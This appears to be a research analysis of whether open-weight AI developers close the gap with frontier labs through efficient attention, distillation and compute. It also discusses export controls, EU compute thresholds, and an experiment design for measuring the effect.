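Followers are unlikely to invent better methods faster than the leaders. A shortage of chips may encourage them to take risks on methods that save compute, as DeepSeek did with latent attention. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

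Copying helps, but followers still have to find out what works and train a new model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team used perhaps half the compute, but its model scored 80.3% on one measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Leaders can copy published methods such as efficient attention as easily as followers can, so these methods do not favour followers in the way that distillation does.

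Distillation lets a follower benefit from another developer's compute. DeepSeek taught smaller Qwen models to reason using about 800,000 examples from R1, which is only about 4 billion tokens at roughly 5,000 tokens each. Epoch AI estimates that these models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a science test, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a mathematics test.

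Distillation probably saves less across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but its other improvements contributed too. Very small students also lose much of their teacher's performance. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA, while its 32-billion-parameter student scores 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scores 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it, and that followers still need their own reinforcement learning.

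It is disputed how much followers have done this. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models.

Epoch AI reports the accusation but no reply from the three companies. Their published methods include distillation from their own models. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own for K3 and then combined their skills in one model. Outputs from Claude could still have entered the data at another stage. Some researchers look for such borrowing by comparing which words and phrases models overuse. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini, but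 Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

### The causes on a common scale

The next table roughly compares the sizes of these effects. It converts savings in compute into ECI points, using the slope from Ho and colleagues, and then converts those points into time at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The first two rows use the limit on savings given in the discussion of theory.

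| Change | Equivalent increase in compute | ECI points | Frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention takes 10% of training cost and becomes ten times cheaper | 1.1× | 0.4 | 10 days |
| Reinforcement learning takes half the budget and becomes 2.5 times faster | 1.4× | 1.4 | 5 weeks |
| All of K3's claimed efficiency gains | 2.5× | 3.5 | 3 months |
| Distillation, if it saves two thirds of the compute | 3× | 4.2 | 4 months |
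| K3's extra active parameters, with K2's amount of text | 3.25× | 4.5 | 4 months |
| A tenfold larger budget | 10× | 8.8 | 8 months |

The slope comes from comparisons within families of models that share a training recipe, so it may not hold for a developer who spends the savings on more reinforcement learning. This is the main reason we don't know the size of the effect. Long attempts may teach a model skills that extra pre-training can't, in which case the figure in the second row is far too low. DeepSeek reports that scores on extremely long tasks kept improving when it extended reinforcement learning to a million tokens of context. Without efficient attention, DeepSeek might not have been able to afford that training.

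Some developers have less to gain from long-context efficiency. The six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family distinct from Moonshot's Kimi K2, have up to about 380 billion parameters and were all pre-trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. At that length, their total pre-training compute would have been only slightly lower even if attention had required no compute.

### A test by timing

Followers' average lag did not shrink after efficient long-context methods became public, which suggests that these methods did not give them a large advantage. DeepSeek released sparse attention in September 2025, and Moonshot published Kimi Linear in October. The average lag on the ECI was four months in early 2026, slightly longer than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.5 months.

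This counts against a large and immediate effect, but the test is weak because the open models that led for most of that period did not use the new methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest open-weight score until 26 January, Kimi K2.5 until 6 April, GLM-5.1 until 19 April and Kimi K2.6 until the averaging period ended on 28 May. V3.2 and GLM-5.1 use sparse attention. The two Kimi models, which led on 109 of the 148 days, keep K2's design, which attends to every token.

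Followers could also benefit from long-context methods without the lag shrinking, if the leaders adopted equally good methods or if the benefit was just enough to offset the leaders' growing budgets. Cloutier and colleagues offer another explanation for a longer lag, which is that the gap is cyclical. In their view, a leading laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era and the others then work out how it did so. Early 2026 came soon after the start of what they define as the agentic era, so followers would be expected to be further behind then.

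The usual measure of lag also looks backwards, to when the leaders were at a follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the time the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. That forward-looking measure suits this question better because it covers the period in which followers could use a new method. On Epoch AI's scores, open models took 9.4 months to pass OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 8.4 months to pass GPT-5. The wait fell by a month, but in both cases the first open models to pass were Kimi models that attend to every token.

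Kimi K3, the first leading open model with a linear-attention hybrid, arrived in July, after the period that Epoch AI averaged. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that it rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. A later average would include K3, but K3 is also much larger than its predecessor, and its size could be the reason for a smaller lag rather than its linear attention.

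### Does compute still limit followers?

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful training chips and the equipment to make them (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese models have still trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

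Efficiency is only one way they have managed this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Chinese companies can also rent chips through cloud services. The controls have therefore reduced these developers' compute by less than the rules suggest, so we can't attribute everything they achieved to better methods.

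The developers don't claim to have overcome the limit. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when K3 came out because it lacked the chips to serve more customers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

More efficient long-context processing could help most in this situation, because it frees chips that a developer can't easily replace. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, and more efficient attention halves the number it needs for that. The share left for training rises from 40% to 70%, which is 1.75 times as much compute. By the slope used above, that is worth about two ECI points. A leader with the same division of chips would gain the same factor, but it could also have bought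 more chips. Lower costs may also attract new customers who use up the freed capacity.

Josephson expects export controls to slow followers mainly by making it harder to discover and test methods that only work at large scale, a handicap that published methods reduce.

### Compute thresholds

Governments also use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer additional duties. Every open-weight model in the table of training compute falls below this threshold. GPT-4 is above it with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the March 2023 version scores 22 points lower than Kimi K2.5.

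The newest open models are close to the line of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reach it with 34 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the model used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only 3% below the line, a gap much smaller than the likely error. K3 would cross the line after 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the 15.5 trillion used for K2, so it is probably above.

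The formula leaves out attention, which adds little to the total when it is sparse but can add a lot when a model attends to every token of a long sequence. Two developers could therefore train equally capable models on long sequences, and only the one with the less efficient design would exceed the threshold.

Critics of fixed thresholds can point to such cases. Josephson argues that useful limits are becoming harder to define because capabilities can improve with less compute than expected, and because models can improve by reasoning longer when in use. Distillation adds to the problem if regulators count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also many weaker ones from small developers who would struggle with the extra duties.

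There is still a good case for using compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas benchmark scores come later and depend on who runs the tests. Epoch AI still considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, so a compute threshold is likely to include most of the leaders. The EU can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The evidence on open models favors using that power and revising the threshold regularly over abandoning compute as a measure.

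### An experiment that could measure the effect

To isolate the contribution of efficient attention, a developer would train one model with full attention and another with a sparse or hybrid design, keeping the data, optimizer, number of active parameters and reinforcement-learning tasks the same. Both models would get the same total budget, including context extension and generating attempts at the tasks. It would be better to measure that budget in GPU-hours than in FLOP, because a processor waiting for memory costs money without doing arithmetic.

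Any compute the efficient model saved would go toward training it more. If the compute budget covered 10,000 long attempts with full attention, and efficient attention cut the compute per attempt by a factor of 2.5, the efficient model would learn from 25,000. Comparing the full-attention model with a third model that has efficient attention but only 10,000 attempts would show whether the design itself helps or harms. The difference between the two efficient models would measure the value of the extra training.

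The tests should use long agent tasks, since short benchmarks would miss most of the benefit. They would also need many tasks. With 500 tasks, one attempt at each and success rates near 50%, two equally good models could differ by six percentage points by chance alone.

Published experiments cover parts of this design. Moonshot trained the models in its Kimi Linear comparison on the same text but with different amounts of total compute, and did not test them on long agent tasks. DeepSeek gave the experimental version of V3.2, which uses sparse attention, the same post-training as its full-attention predecessor, but the sparse model had already received extra training.

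*KITE* (2026) is a good example of how to do the accounting. The method expands a model of 34 billion parameters into one of 67 billion and keeps the original to read prompts. The comparison counts the 168 billion tokens used to train the original as well as the 223 billion used to train the expanded version. Counting only the latter would have left out 43% of the tokens. The baselines are ordinary models of 47 and 63 billion parameters from the same family, so their design and training are similar.

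A small version of the experiment would be affordable. Pre-training a model of Kimi Linear's size on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 18,000 H100-hours at 40% of rated speed, or $35,000 at $2 an hour. Long reinforcement learning would add to the cost. Pre-training a twin of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $14 million, and few developers would pay that for a model they expect to be worse. Running the experiment at several smaller sizes would show whether the benefit grows with the budget, and so whether it favours leaders. The experiment still couldn't show how much followers gain on their rivals unless the closed laboratories disclosed what kind of attention they use.
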